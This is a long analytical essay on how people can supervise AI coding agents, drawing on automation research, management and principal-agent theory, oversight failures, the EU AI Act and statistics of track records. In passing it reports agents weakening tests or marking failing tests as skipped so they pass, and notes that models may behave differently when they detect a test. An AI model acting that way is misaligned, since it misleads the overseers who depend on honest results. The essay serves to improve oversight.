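The evidence for the harmful half of the pattern is thin. Only nine of the experiments measured how people did after taking over. More automation went with worse results in five of them, made no difference in two and went with better results in the other two. In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, tau was −0.84. The averages for taking over and for situation awareness were statistically significant only barely, and only in a one-sided test, which doesn't allow for the possibility that automation helps. A two-sided test would double both p-values and push them above the usual 5% threshold. Tau also compares only rankings,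 so it doesn't measure how much worse anyone did.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning make the more basic objection that most of the people in these experiments were students doing tasks they had learned in a few hours. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Two used military personnel, one air traffic controllers and one airline pilots. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that more automation reduced it. Only the experiment with controllers measured what happened when people took over from the automation, and it found that more automation had no effect.

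Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own experiment, with licensed nuclear plant operators in a full control room simulator. The operators had better situation awareness when more of their procedures were automated. The researchers conclude that the trade-off may hold for simple work, but that there is little evidence for it in complex work.

They have a strong case about situation awareness but a much weaker one about taking over, because a single experiment that finds no effect can't show that professionals are unaffected. Onnasch and colleagues are probably right about the direction of the effect, but their averages are not a sound basis for predicting how an experienced engineer will cope when an agent fails.

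Professionals may do better because they know the system well enough to fill in what they missed. A controller who looks up from another task can tell a lot from the positions of a few aircraft. If so, expertise partly makes up for not following the details, so it matters a great deal whether that expertise survives years of supervising.

### The skill to judge or take over

Bainbridge thought an operator's skill at controlling a process would not survive without practice. She cites studies in which experienced operators brought a process to a new level quickly and smoothly, with few actions, while beginners kept overshooting. An expert who has only monitored for a long time may have become a beginner again. When he takes over and the readings look odd, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged his last action.

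Knowledge fades as well as dexterity, because people more easily recall what they use often. They also learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would lack those skills.

In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* of four Polish clinics that had introduced an AI system to point out growths during colonoscopies. The clinics still did some colonoscopies without the system, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients before to 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19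 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

A fall of six percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. It is alarming if a few months of assistance did that to experts. But the study has no comparison group of clinics that went without AI over the same period, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could explain some of the fall. The study also can't show whether the doctors lost skill or only alertness, which would be easier to reverse. Doctors who had got used to the system marking growths for them may have searched less hard when it was off, but still been able to recognise a growth they looked at.

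For programmers, the best evidence is about learning a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 programmers a task that used a Python library they didn't know, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without help. Those who had used AI averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults in code. The AI users finished the task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

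The assistant in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was a chatbot that answered questions and wrote code on request. An agent that did the whole task would leave its user even less to think about, so it could affect learning more. But Shen and Tamkin tested people right after a single short task. Their experiment doesn't show whether the gap would last, or whether people who already know a library forget it when an agent takes over.

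Some of the programmers who used AI learned nearly as much as those who didn't. They tended to ask the assistant for explanations or ask it conceptual questions, while those who just had it write the code scored worst. This is encouraging, but the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

Engineers at Anthropic disagree about how much this matters. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them about using Claude. Some worried about what the company calls the "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise the agent but may lose those skills by using it. One engineer worried less about losing the ability to do the work alone than about losing the ability to use AI safely.

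Another engineer explained that someone who tracks down a difficult bug by hand reads a lot of documentation and code that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug, but learns how the whole system works along the way. When Claude goes straight to the bug, the engineer skips that reading and misses knowledge needed to judge the next fix.

Others weren't concerned. One admitted to losing skills but said they could come back if needed. Another said that worrying about getting rusty assumes programming will go back to how it was, which they didn't expect. This is a fair reply about writing code, since few programmers miss managing a computer's memory by hand. It is less convincing for supervision, because an engineer who never writes code again still has to recognise bad code. One security engineer recalled Claude proposing something "really smart in the dangerous way", which only someone with experience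 would have caught.

These are opinions rather than measurements. The answers weren't anonymous, many of the participants had volunteered, and people are poor judges of what they have forgotten. One senior engineer said they mostly used AI where they already knew what the answer should look like, but they had gained that knowledge "the hard way", before the tools existed. That engineer is in the same position as Bainbridge's former manual operators, and doesn't yet know how the next generation will manage.

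### What changes when the work can wait

In most of the older experiments, people had to take over within seconds. But an engineer supervising a coding agent can usually stop it, read what it did and decide the next day.

Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depends on how easily the process can be shut down and how quickly the failure develops. If shutting down is simple and cheap, she recommends that the process shut itself down when something goes wrong. If the process can safely be left for several minutes, a person has time to work out what is happening, and she observes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure. The response must be automatic only if a failure develops within seconds. If nobody can make that automatic response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the process should not be built.

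Being able to wait mostly solves the problem of not knowing the current state. The engineer can take the half-hour that the plant operators took before their shift, but only when she needs it. Suppose she reads 50 of the 200 changes, which takes 10 hours, and each week she later learns of five problems in the rest that each take an hour of reading to understand. Her total is 15 hours, and her leverage drops from 20 changes an hour to about 13, compared with five if she read everything. There would have to be 30 such problems a week before she spent as much time as she would by reading everything from the start.

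That only works if the agent stops when the engineer tells it to, the logs are complete and repairing any damage can wait. She can't undo some actions, such as emailing a customer, so she has to step in before the agent takes them. While she is away, other agents may also build on a faulty change, which can make it harder to reconstruct the state of the work.

Waiting helps much less with alertness, although it does remove the ten-second limit. In the simulator, a malfunction that nobody caught corrected itself, whereas a harmful change stays in the code and the logs, where the engineer can still find it next week. But she needs a reason to look. If she approved the change on Monday without noticing the fault, she has no more reason to reread it than any of the other 199 changes. She will let the agents continue because she thinks everything is fine, even though she could stop them at any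 time.

The extra time helps somewhat with lost skill. An engineer who has forgotten how the billing code works can look it up, ask a colleague or try things out on a copy, and she doesn't need the fine timing that Bainbridge's operators lost. But the log only records what the agent did, so she has to know what it should have done. If she no longer remembers that the billing code reads the dates the agent has just changed, she can pause the work for a week, read every line of the log and still approve the change. A former expert may relearn this in a few weeks of hands-on work, as the Anthropic engineer expected, but a newcomer who has only ever supervised agents has to learn it for the first time.

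## What can managers and clients of contractors teach, and where does the comparison fail?

Managers are responsible for work they don't watch. In *High Output Management* (1983), Andrew Grove, who ran the chipmaker Intel, argues that how closely a manager supervises someone should depend on that person's "task-relevant maturity", meaning their experience with the particular task, their training and their readiness to take responsibility.

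Someone new to a task needs to be told what to do, when and how. As they improve, the manager can discuss more and dictate less, and eventually need only agree on objectives and check progress. Intel once moved an outstanding sales manager into a factory job of similar size, and he struggled. He was as capable as before but knew nothing about running a factory. Grove admits that Intel should have expected this, and that it had confused general competence with experience of the task.

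Grove thinks managers should always monitor delegated work to some extent, because "delegation without follow-through is abdication". He borrows his methods from factory quality control. Managers should review rough drafts, while basic mistakes are still easy to fix, and look into details at random. They should check less often as the person's record on that task improves. He considers it harmful to meddle by taking over the person's decisions, because people who experience this often enough stop solving problems themselves.

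Grove suggests spending about half a day a week on each subordinate, which gives a full-time supervisor six to eight people. At that rate, the engineer's ten agents would take up her whole week, so she has too many by his standard even if she does nothing else.

Grove also advises managers to delegate the tasks they know best, because those are the easiest to monitor. This is good advice at the time of the handover, but a manager who never does the task again may not keep that knowledge for long.

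### The principal-agent problem

Economists study delegation as the principal-agent problem. A principal wants something done, and an agent, who in the classic theory is a person, does it. She can't see everything he does, and he has interests of his own. Both conditions matter, because she could pay him only for doing the right things if she saw everything, and she wouldn't need to look if he wanted exactly what she wanted.

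A client or manager can usually see the result of the work, but the result also depends on luck. In *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström uses the example of a machine repairman whose effort affects how long the machine runs before it breaks down. If the owner pays him a flat wage, he has no reason to take care. If she pays him by running time, he loses money whenever the machine breaks down through bad luck, and she has to compensate him for that risk. In Holmström's numerical example, the best contract based on running time alone gets half the effort that would be ideal if the owner could observe effort.

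Holmström then proves that any information about the worker's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract for both sides if it reveals something about his effort that the result doesn't. The owner can learn something from a worn part that the worker replaced, but nothing from a time sheet that he would fill in the same way whatever he did.

The same test helps the engineer decide what to look at. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent properly checked the billing code in half of the runs that changed how her program stores dates. It opened the billing files in 80% of the runs with a proper check and in 10% of the others. If she sees in the log that it opened them, the chance that it did the check rises from 50% to 89%. The agent writes "checked for side effects" in its closing summary in 95% of runs of both kinds, so reading the summary, though quicker, leaves the chance at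 50%.

Luck that affects everyone can also mislead a manager. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that companies often don't adjust a chief executive's bonus for how rival firms did, although a rise in the oil price raises profits at all oil companies. Similarly, an agent's high success rate may only reflect an easy week of tasks. Giving a second agent some of the same tasks would help show whether they were easy.

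Judging work by a measure can also distort it. Holmström later showed that a manager whose bonus depends on short-term cash flow may neglect the company's long-term health (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016*, 2016). A coding agent has no bonus, but one told to make the tests pass may weaken a test instead of fixing the code.

In a 1997 paper on authority in organisations, Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole asked what happens when a superior has too much to look at. They distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which belongs to whoever effectively makes the decision. A superior who hasn't studied a proposal can only accept or block it. If most proposals are good enough, she will accept it, and the subordinate has in effect decided.

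Suppose a manager has 10 hours a week to study proposals, each proposal takes an hour, and each worker brings her five a week. With two workers, she can study all 10. With eight, she can study only 10 of the 40, and she signs the other 30 because someone she trusts recommended them. She can still veto any of the 40, but she uses her own judgement on only a quarter of them. The engineer is in the same position if she reads 50 of her 200 changes and approves the rest unread.

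Aghion and Tirole show that overload can benefit a manager, because subordinates who don't expect to be overruled work harder at finding good proposals. A busy supervisor doesn't make an AI agent try harder, so the engineer gives up as much control as the overloaded manager but only saves time. She loses less the more often the agent makes the choice she would have made.

### How clients protect themselves

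Brockman compared using agents to hiring a general contractor and leaving most of the details to them. A client can do that partly because she has other protections.

The first is an acceptance test, which the client and contractor agree on before work begins. For example, a heating system might have to keep every room at 20 degrees when it is five below zero outside. The client can run the test without understanding boilers, but it covers only what somebody thought to specify, so an unbearably noisy system could still pass.

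Acceptance tests work for AI agents too, and some researchers would make them compulsory. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind framework under which nobody should assign an agent a task unless software can verify the outcome. Huang argues that an instruction without a verifiable outcome amounts to a licence to act. The rule seems too strict for work that a person can inspect and throw away, such as three designs for a checkout page, but it is about right for an agent that can delete customers' records.

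Clients also pay in stages. For example, an inspector checks the wiring before plaster covers it, and the client pays for that stage only if the wiring passes. This limits what she can lose and ensures that someone checks the work while faults are still visible. She may also hold back part of the price until the end. The engineer has no payment to withhold from an agent, but she can grant permissions in stages. The agent might first write a plan, then work on a copy of the program, and change the live service only after each earlier stage has passed.

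A warranty covers faults that nobody could see at handover. If the contractor must repair whatever fails in the first year, he has a reason to do the work properly, even inside the walls. Liability covers larger losses. If the roof collapses, the client can sue, and the contractor's insurer may pay. Both protections let people who know nothing about roofs hire a roofer with some confidence.

An AI agent can't honour a warranty or pay damages. The company that sells it could, but standard software terms usually exclude or cap the seller's liability. The user will probably bear the cost of faults herself, so she has to catch ones that a contractor's client could miss and still be compensated for.

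### When the client can no longer judge the work

Even a good contract relies on someone on the client's side who can tell whether the work is sound. An organisation that contracts out the work for long enough may lose those people.

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, killing its crew of seven, because a piece of insulating foam had damaged its left wing during launch. NASA had handed much of the shuttle's daily operation to a contractor, United Space Alliance, in 1996. It moved from "oversight", in which its own staff checked the work, towards "insight", in which they relied more on the contractor's data. The accident investigation board concluded that years of outsourcing and staff cuts had stripped NASA of the experience and hands-on knowledge it once used to oversee safety.

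While *Columbia* was in orbit, Boeing engineers estimated the damage from a foam strike using a program based on tests with debris hundreds of times smaller. The program predicted serious damage, but the engineers discounted the result because they thought the program overestimated damage. Senior NASA managers had the report, but they accepted its reassuring conclusion without asking how uncertain it was or whether the program was suitable for a piece of foam that size.

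Outsourcing was only part of the cause. It left NASA with fewer people who could ask the right question, but there were still some. Some engineers, including at least one at NASA, were worried enough to seek photographs of the wing, and managers didn't pursue the requests. Foam had struck earlier shuttles without disaster, so managers had come to treat it as a maintenance problem.

Oversight of the Boeing 737 MAX had a different weakness. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer's own employees approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. About 1,500 Boeing employees had this role, and the FAA office overseeing them had fewer than 50 staff. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the MAX's certification plans, and by late 2016 it had delegated almost nine in ten, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general.

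Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a false reading from one sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. During development, Boeing had made MCAS more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to learn didn't know about the extension. In a 2021 settlement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its employees had deceived those officials.

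Delegation alone doesn't explain this, because the FAA had delegated certification work for decades while flying became much safer. It could hardly have hired enough engineers to do everything itself. But the people approving the design worked for the company that needed the approval, and some officials kept relying on an outdated description of MCAS. An engineer repeats the first mistake on a small scale if she lets an agent write the only tests of its own code, and the second if she approves a plan and never checks whether the agent kept to it.

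### How agents differ from people

Legal scholar Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) treats the use of AI agents as a new version of the principal-agent problem. Suppose a user gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make a million dollars on a retail website. The agent will soon have more information than she does about its actions. It's unclear how much discretion she has given it, whether it should put her interests first when it deals with other people, and whether it may delegate parts of the job to other agents.

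Kolt argues that the usual remedies fit AI agents badly. Financial incentives work on people because people care about money, but programming an agent to care about its own money would create the conflict of interest that incentives are meant to fix. Monitoring is hard when agents work faster than people can follow. Punishment has little effect on an agent, which has no savings, career or reputation to lose. The engineer can stop using an agent that does bad work, but starting another copy of the same model is effectively rehiring it.

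He adds that incentives also address the wrong problem, because human agents often do harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents often do it through incompetence. This is a useful correction to the economic theory, but the distinction between disloyalty and incompetence isn't always clear. Training rewards a model for certain results, so an agent can learn to pass the check instead of serving the task's purpose. The engineer whose agent weakens a test can't fix that by explaining the task better, and to her it looks much like disloyalty.

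The main differences that affect supervision are below.

| Feature | Employee or contractor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of bad work to the one who did it | May lose pay, a job, a licence or a reputation | None |
| Errors across ten workers | Mostly different | Often the same, if they are copies of one model |
| Change over time | Usually gradual | Can be sudden, after a model update |
| Competence | Fairly predictable from related work | Uneven, with failures on tasks that look easy |
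| Learning from a mistake | Usually remembers it | Often needs someone to change its instructions or saved notes |
| Record of the work | Partial, and often from memory | Can include every action |
| Retesting | Slow and expensive | Cheap, and can start from the same conditions each time |
| Second check | Takes another person's time | Another system can check every change |

Shared errors make a fleet of agents harder to judge than a human team of the same size. Suppose each of ten workers has a 5% chance of misreading an instruction. If they are people who err independently, there is a 40% chance that at least one misreads it and practically no chance that all ten do. If they are copies that always err together, there is a 95% chance that none misreads it and a 5% chance that all ten do. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the engineer with ten copies will see long stretches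 of perfect work and then the same fault everywhere. Real agents fall in between, because their tasks differ and their output varies from run to run. When she finds a shared fault, though, she knows what to look for in the other nine agents' work.

A model update can make an agent's record out of date. Intel's sales manager got into trouble because his job changed, but an agent's model may change while its job stays the same, perhaps without the engineer noticing. Although the new model is usually better on average, it may be worse at the task she has stopped checking.

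Managers routinely trust people with easy tasks after seeing them do hard ones. Someone who can redesign a database can almost certainly rename a column safely, so the manager doesn't check the renaming. This inference is less reliable for AI agents, because an agent that solves a difficult problem may still make a mistake on a simple one. Its impressive work can also make the manager less inclined to check.

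In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than people. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to record their activities automatically and in detail. Few managers could get such a record from an employee, and even fewer would be justified in asking for one. But the record helps only if someone uses it, and few of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed used such records.

The engineer's largest advantage over a manager is probably that she can retest an agent easily. After a model update, she can give it 50 old tasks with known answers and have the results by morning. She can also give it the same task 20 times to see how often it fails. An employee wouldn't put up with this, and would remember the answers by the second attempt. The engineer still needs statistics to work out how many successes justify checking less, and the old tasks have to resemble the new ones.

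A second system can also check every change, which would be far too expensive to have people do. Suppose the checker catches 80% of harmful changes, whatever their cause. With two harmful changes a week, it misses 0.4 on average. But if the checker is a copy of the model that wrote the code, it may overlook the same problems. If it misses half of the harmful changes for that reason and catches 80% of the rest, it misses 1.2 a week, three times as many. Kolt also warns that monitoring agents have the same weaknesses as other agents, and that their presence may lead people to trust the whole system more.

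### Which management rules survive

Grove's central rule applies to agents, and it matters more for them than for people. The engineer should judge an agent by its record on the particular kind of task, with the same model and tools, and start a new record when the kind of task, the model or the tools change. His rule against abdication also applies, because nobody else is answerable for the work. His advice to look at early drafts and make random checks applies too, though how many checks she needs is a separate question.

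The rule against meddling mostly doesn't apply to agents. Grove objected to meddling because it makes people passive, but ten corrections in an afternoon won't discourage an agent. Correcting it does take the engineer's time, and sometimes she will replace a good decision with a worse one. If she has information that the agent lacks, she may as well provide it.

Grove also recommends a shortcut that works much less well on agents. When someone at Intel requested expensive equipment, managers asked him specific questions about the request and approved it if his answers were convincing. They could judge his thinking without repeating it, because someone who hasn't thought a proposal through usually struggles to answer. A language model can produce a fluent answer either way. The engineer can still ask questions, but she should ask for things she can check, such as the line of code that reads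 the dates.

Managers also commonly let people learn from their mistakes. Grove disliked this even for people, because the mistakes hurt customers. With an agent, customers may be hurt without anyone learning from the mistake, unless the engineer changes the agent's instructions or adds a test that would catch the mistake next time.

Under the common law that Kolt describes, someone acting for a principal can normally appoint a helper only if he reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when he can't reach her. This rule is worth keeping for coding agents, which routinely start subagents. The engineer probably doesn't need to approve each subagent, but no subagent should be able to do anything that she hasn't allowed the first agent to do.

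### Should people treat agents as colleagues?

In *AI & Humans* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that much of classic management carries over to teams that include AI agents. They draw heavily on Anthropic's account of building a research tool in which a lead agent assigns work to other agents. The system worked best when the lead agent gave each agent a clear objective, a description of the output, and guidance on tools and boundaries, much as a manual for new managers would recommend.

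This is good evidence about how to give instructions but weaker evidence about supervision, because Anthropic was trying to get better research out of the agents. An arrangement that improves the average result doesn't necessarily catch more of the harmful results. Schneier and Sanders do tell human teams to check the agents' code and redirect the agents when needed.

*Your AI agent can be a teammate* (Ferrazzi and Smith, 2026) reports a survey in which 76% of executives saw AI agents as more like coworkers than tools. It describes five ways people think of an agent: as a tool, an intern, a service provider, a teammate or an expert. Each leads to its own mistakes. People may defer to an "expert", assume that a "teammate" knows the organisation's background, or waste time correcting an "intern" that already does the job reliably. Ferrazzi and Smith recommend choosing the role to fit the task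 and the agent's record, which is close to Grove's rule.

They also cite research by Emma Wiles of Boston University, which found that people caught 18% fewer errors when they thought the work came from an "AI employee" rather than a chatbot. If the engineer normally catches 80% of the harmful changes she reads, and the label affected her equally, she would catch about 66%. Reading all 200 changes, she would miss about 0.7 harmful ones a week instead of 0.4.

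Ferrazzi and Smith conclude that companies should keep the language of teammates and add clearer standards and oversight, but their evidence better supports dropping that language. A company can write equally clear standards for a tool, and the word "employee" suggests someone who will remember last week's correction and suffer if the work goes wrong. A single result about one label doesn't settle the matter, and comparing an agent with an intern may still help a beginner write better instructions. People can use a manager's methods without assuming that an agent is like the workers a manager supervises.

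### What the law leaves with the user

The law mostly doesn't treat AI agents as colleagues either. Kolt quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American common law, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Some scholars want to change this as programs become more autonomous. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) uses the law of agency as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and argues against applying it directly. Kolt also uses it mainly to analyse the problem, so the two disagree less than they seem to. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) objects that this approach relies on the common law and leaves out other legal systems, including civil law.

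The European Union's AI Act sets special requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and education. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and stop it.

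Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system in their work. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and tell the developer and the authorities. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

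None of these duties binds deployers yet. They were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that came into force that July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts. The high-risk rules would normally cover an agent that ranks job applicants, but usually not an ordinary coding agent.

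Huang complains that Article 14 doesn't specify whether people must oversee single operations or their combined result. Under the Act, oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context. One rule that covers both lifts and lending probably can't be more precise, but this one leaves the deployer to decide what a person has to look at.

The requirement for competent overseers may be harder to meet than the requirement to keep logs. Suppose a company uses an agent to rank 500 applicants and appoints an experienced recruiter to oversee it, with full authority to change the ranking. If she reads only the top 20 applications, she can't tell whether the agent wrongly ranked a strong applicant 300th. And after a few years, her successor may be someone who has never sorted applications by hand.

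## What evidence justifies checking an agent less?

Brockman said people should stop following the mechanical details only once they have built trust in the system. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people rely on machines, offers a standard for that trust, which it calls calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who overtrust a system rely on it for things it can't do. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to step in when its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. People who distrust a system refuse help they could safely use, as operators in some paper mills did when they rejected automatic controllers.

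The engineer with ten agents needs different levels of trust for different tasks. Lee and See recommend trusting each function of a system only as much as is justified, and adjusting that trust when circumstances change what the system can do. The engineer may have good reason to let her agents fix spelling mistakes without reading the changes, but no good reason to let them edit the billing code that way. She may have reason to reconsider both decisions after a model update.

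Lee and See describe three bases for trust: performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation), and purpose (what its designers built it for). Trust that rests on only one of these tends to be fragile. If the engineer relies on an agent only because it hasn't failed yet, she has no reason left to trust it after its first failure.

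The engineer can learn a little about the agent's process. She can't follow a language model's calculations, but she can find out which tests the agent has to run and which files it can reach. Purpose is harder to learn about. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a manager can ask an employee whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation. With an AI agent, the person has to state her reasons beforehand, in a form that the agent can track and she can inspect later. The engineer might write that the date format is changing to suit a new supplier and that no invoice should change as a result. This gives her something to check the work against, but it doesn't prove that the agent will act on the reason, so she still has to look at what it does.

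Most of her evidence will therefore be about performance. She has a good case for checking less if mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, if she can verify the results, and if the agent has a long record on the same kind of task with the same model and tools. The agent should also stay within its authority and report its failures honestly.

### When a check pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a change is harmful, L the loss if it goes out, d the share of harmful changes that a check catches, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss on each change is p × L. With one, the engineer pays c and still suffers the loss from the harmful changes she misses, so her expected cost is c + p × (1 − d) × L. The check pays when it lowers her expected cost, which happens when:

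p × d × L > c

Suppose a reviewer takes 12 minutes to read a change and her time is worth $100 an hour, so each check costs $20. If 1% of changes are harmful and she catches 70% of those she reads, the check is worth its cost when a harmful change would cause a loss of more than 20/(0.01 × 0.7), or about $2,860. If she has grown complacent and catches only 30%, the check is harder to justify, because the loss would have to exceed about $6,670.

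The answer varies a great deal between kinds of change, as these invented figures show.

| Change | Chance of harm | Loss if harmful | Expected saving from a check | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | 0.1% | $200 | $0.14 | No |
| New report for internal use | 1% | $1,500 | $10.50 | No |
| Code that calculates invoices | 1% | $20,000 | $140 | Yes |
| Script that deletes old customer records | 0.1% | $1,000,000 | $700 | Yes |

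Checking the deletion script is worth five times as much as checking the invoice code, even though the script is one-tenth as likely to be harmful. An engineer who prioritized the changes that look most likely to be wrong would read the invoice code first.

The rule leaves out three things. She learns about the error rate from each check, so a few checks are worth making even when they cost more than they are expected to save. A loss that would bankrupt the company should count for more than its expected value. And her customers may bear much of the loss from an error, so she will check too little if she counts only her own losses.

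### Cheap mistakes and cheap checks

The loss is often the easiest of the four numbers to change. If an agent works on a separate copy of the program, a bad change does little damage until the work goes live, so the engineer may not need to read much before then.

Few of the actions agents take seem to be irreversible. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of almost a million tool calls did something irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the engineer's agents are similar, about 19 of their 2,400 weekly actions can't be undone, and she could approve those by hand.

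These figures come from Claude's classification of individual tool calls, made with little view of the surrounding systems. An action that looks reversible may not be reversible in practice. The engineer can restore the old date format in a minute, but she can't unsend the invoices that went out with the wrong dates. The loss therefore depends on how long the mistake goes unnoticed as well as on the action. Anthropic also found that 80% of the tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. The other 20% may have had safeguards that Claude couldn't see, or none.

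Verifiable results change the other side of the rule by making checks cheaper. Suppose an automated test costs five cents to run and catches half of the harmful changes. At an error rate of 1%, the test is worth running whenever the loss from a harmful change would exceed $10, so she should run it on nearly everything. The changes that pass have an error rate of about 0.5%. If she is as good at spotting the remaining harmful changes as she was before, her own 12-minute reading is now worth doing only when the loss would exceed about $5,700.

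Passing tests justify checking an agent less only if the tests measure what the user wants. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected users' complaints about agents from Reddit. In one, an agent told to make failing tests pass had marked them to be skipped. The user could verify that no test failed, but this no longer showed that the code worked. A result is usefully verifiable if someone can easily tell whether it is right without relying on anything the agent could have altered.

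### How long a clean record has to be

The rule needs an error rate, which the engineer can only estimate. Suppose she carefully reads 300 changes and finds nothing harmful. If the true rate is p, and errors are independent (one doesn't make another more likely), the chance of 300 clean changes in a row is (1 − p)^300. She can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate at which this chance is below 5%. At the boundary:

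(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 clean results, the upper bound on p is about 1%.

At 200 changes a week, a 1% rate would still mean an average of two harmful changes a week. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 clean results aren't enough to show that.

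| Clean results in a row | Upper bound on the error rate | Harmful changes a week at that rate | Time to read them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 20 | 6 hours |
| 300 | About 1% | 2 | 60 hours |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 0.2 | 600 hours |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 0.02 | 6,000 hours |

The 300 results take her a week and a half of full-time reading, and the 30,000 would take about three years. If she finds one harmful change among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

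She may also miss some of the harmful changes she reads, which weakens the evidence further. If she catches only 70% of them, the upper bound after 300 apparently clean results is about 1.4%, or nearly three harmful changes a week. At 30%, the bound rises to about 3.3%, or nearly seven a week.

To be cautious, she can use the upper bound in the break-even rule. After 300 clean results, she can stop reading changes that would cost less than about $2,860 if they went wrong, because even at the highest rate consistent with her record, reading them would cost more than it saves on average. After 3,000, the limit is about $28,600. A clean record therefore justifies skipping checks only for losses up to a certain size, and even a very good record will not justify ignoring the deletion script.

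### Where a clean record misleads

A good record may cover mostly easy work. If 270 of the 300 changes fixed wording and 30 altered the billing code, the upper bound for billing changes is 10%. For the same reason, Grove's rule is to judge people by their experience with the particular task. The work also tends to get harder as trust grows, because people give an agent bigger tasks after seeing it succeed.

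Mittal and colleagues found that complaints about agents ignoring instructions or departing from the plan fell from 31% of all complaints to 21% between January 2025 and June 2026, while the share about agents running on without progress, wasting resources or stopping early rose. They suggest that models got better at following instructions and people responded by delegating larger tasks. If they're right, many users are relying on records that agents earned on smaller tasks, but the figures can't confirm this because they cover only what people complained about.

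The errors may not be independent either. Suppose the engineer's 300 changes came from 30 instructions, ten from each. If an agent that misreads an instruction gets all ten changes wrong, she has 30 pieces of evidence rather than 300, and the upper bound is again 10%.

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports strong clustering of this kind in GPT-5's results on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An engineer who reruns a task 20 times therefore learns a lot about that task but little about the next one. If an agent has repeatedly done a job well, though, she can trust it on that job more than its average success rate would suggest.

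A clean record is weakest as evidence about rare, large losses. Suppose one change in 10,000 would cost $1 million. Her record of 300 changes would then have a 97% chance of showing no such loss. Yet a check that catches 70% of these losses saves an average of $70 per change and costs $20. To show from the record alone that she can skip such checks, she would need about 105,000 clean changes, which would take her ten years. She would do better to remove the agent's ability to cause the loss.

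Finally, the agent may have built its record while she was watching. If she stopped it whenever it went wrong, her interventions contributed to its good results. Anthropic reported that Claude Code's success rate on its own employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the number of times people stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The drop in interventions makes this better evidence than a rising success rate alone. But people were still stepping in at the end of the year, so these figures don't show how the agent would have done without them.

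The engineer can count her own interventions and treat each one that prevented harm as a failure of the agent. She will learn more by letting the agent finish without intervening, somewhere it can't do damage, and then checking the results. But models can behave differently when they detect a test. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute raised this possibility about its own simulations.

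### When the model or its setting changes

An agent's track record is evidence about one model with a particular set of tools, instructions and permissions. METR chooses the software that connects each model to its tools, and adjusts it before the real test to remove failures that the model didn't cause. The same model might do worse at a company that hasn't made those adjustments.

Some changes matter little. METR (2026) re-estimated the abilities of 14 models using a larger set of tasks and new testing software, and most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error. But METR was retesting the same models, whereas an update to a coding agent often replaces the model itself.

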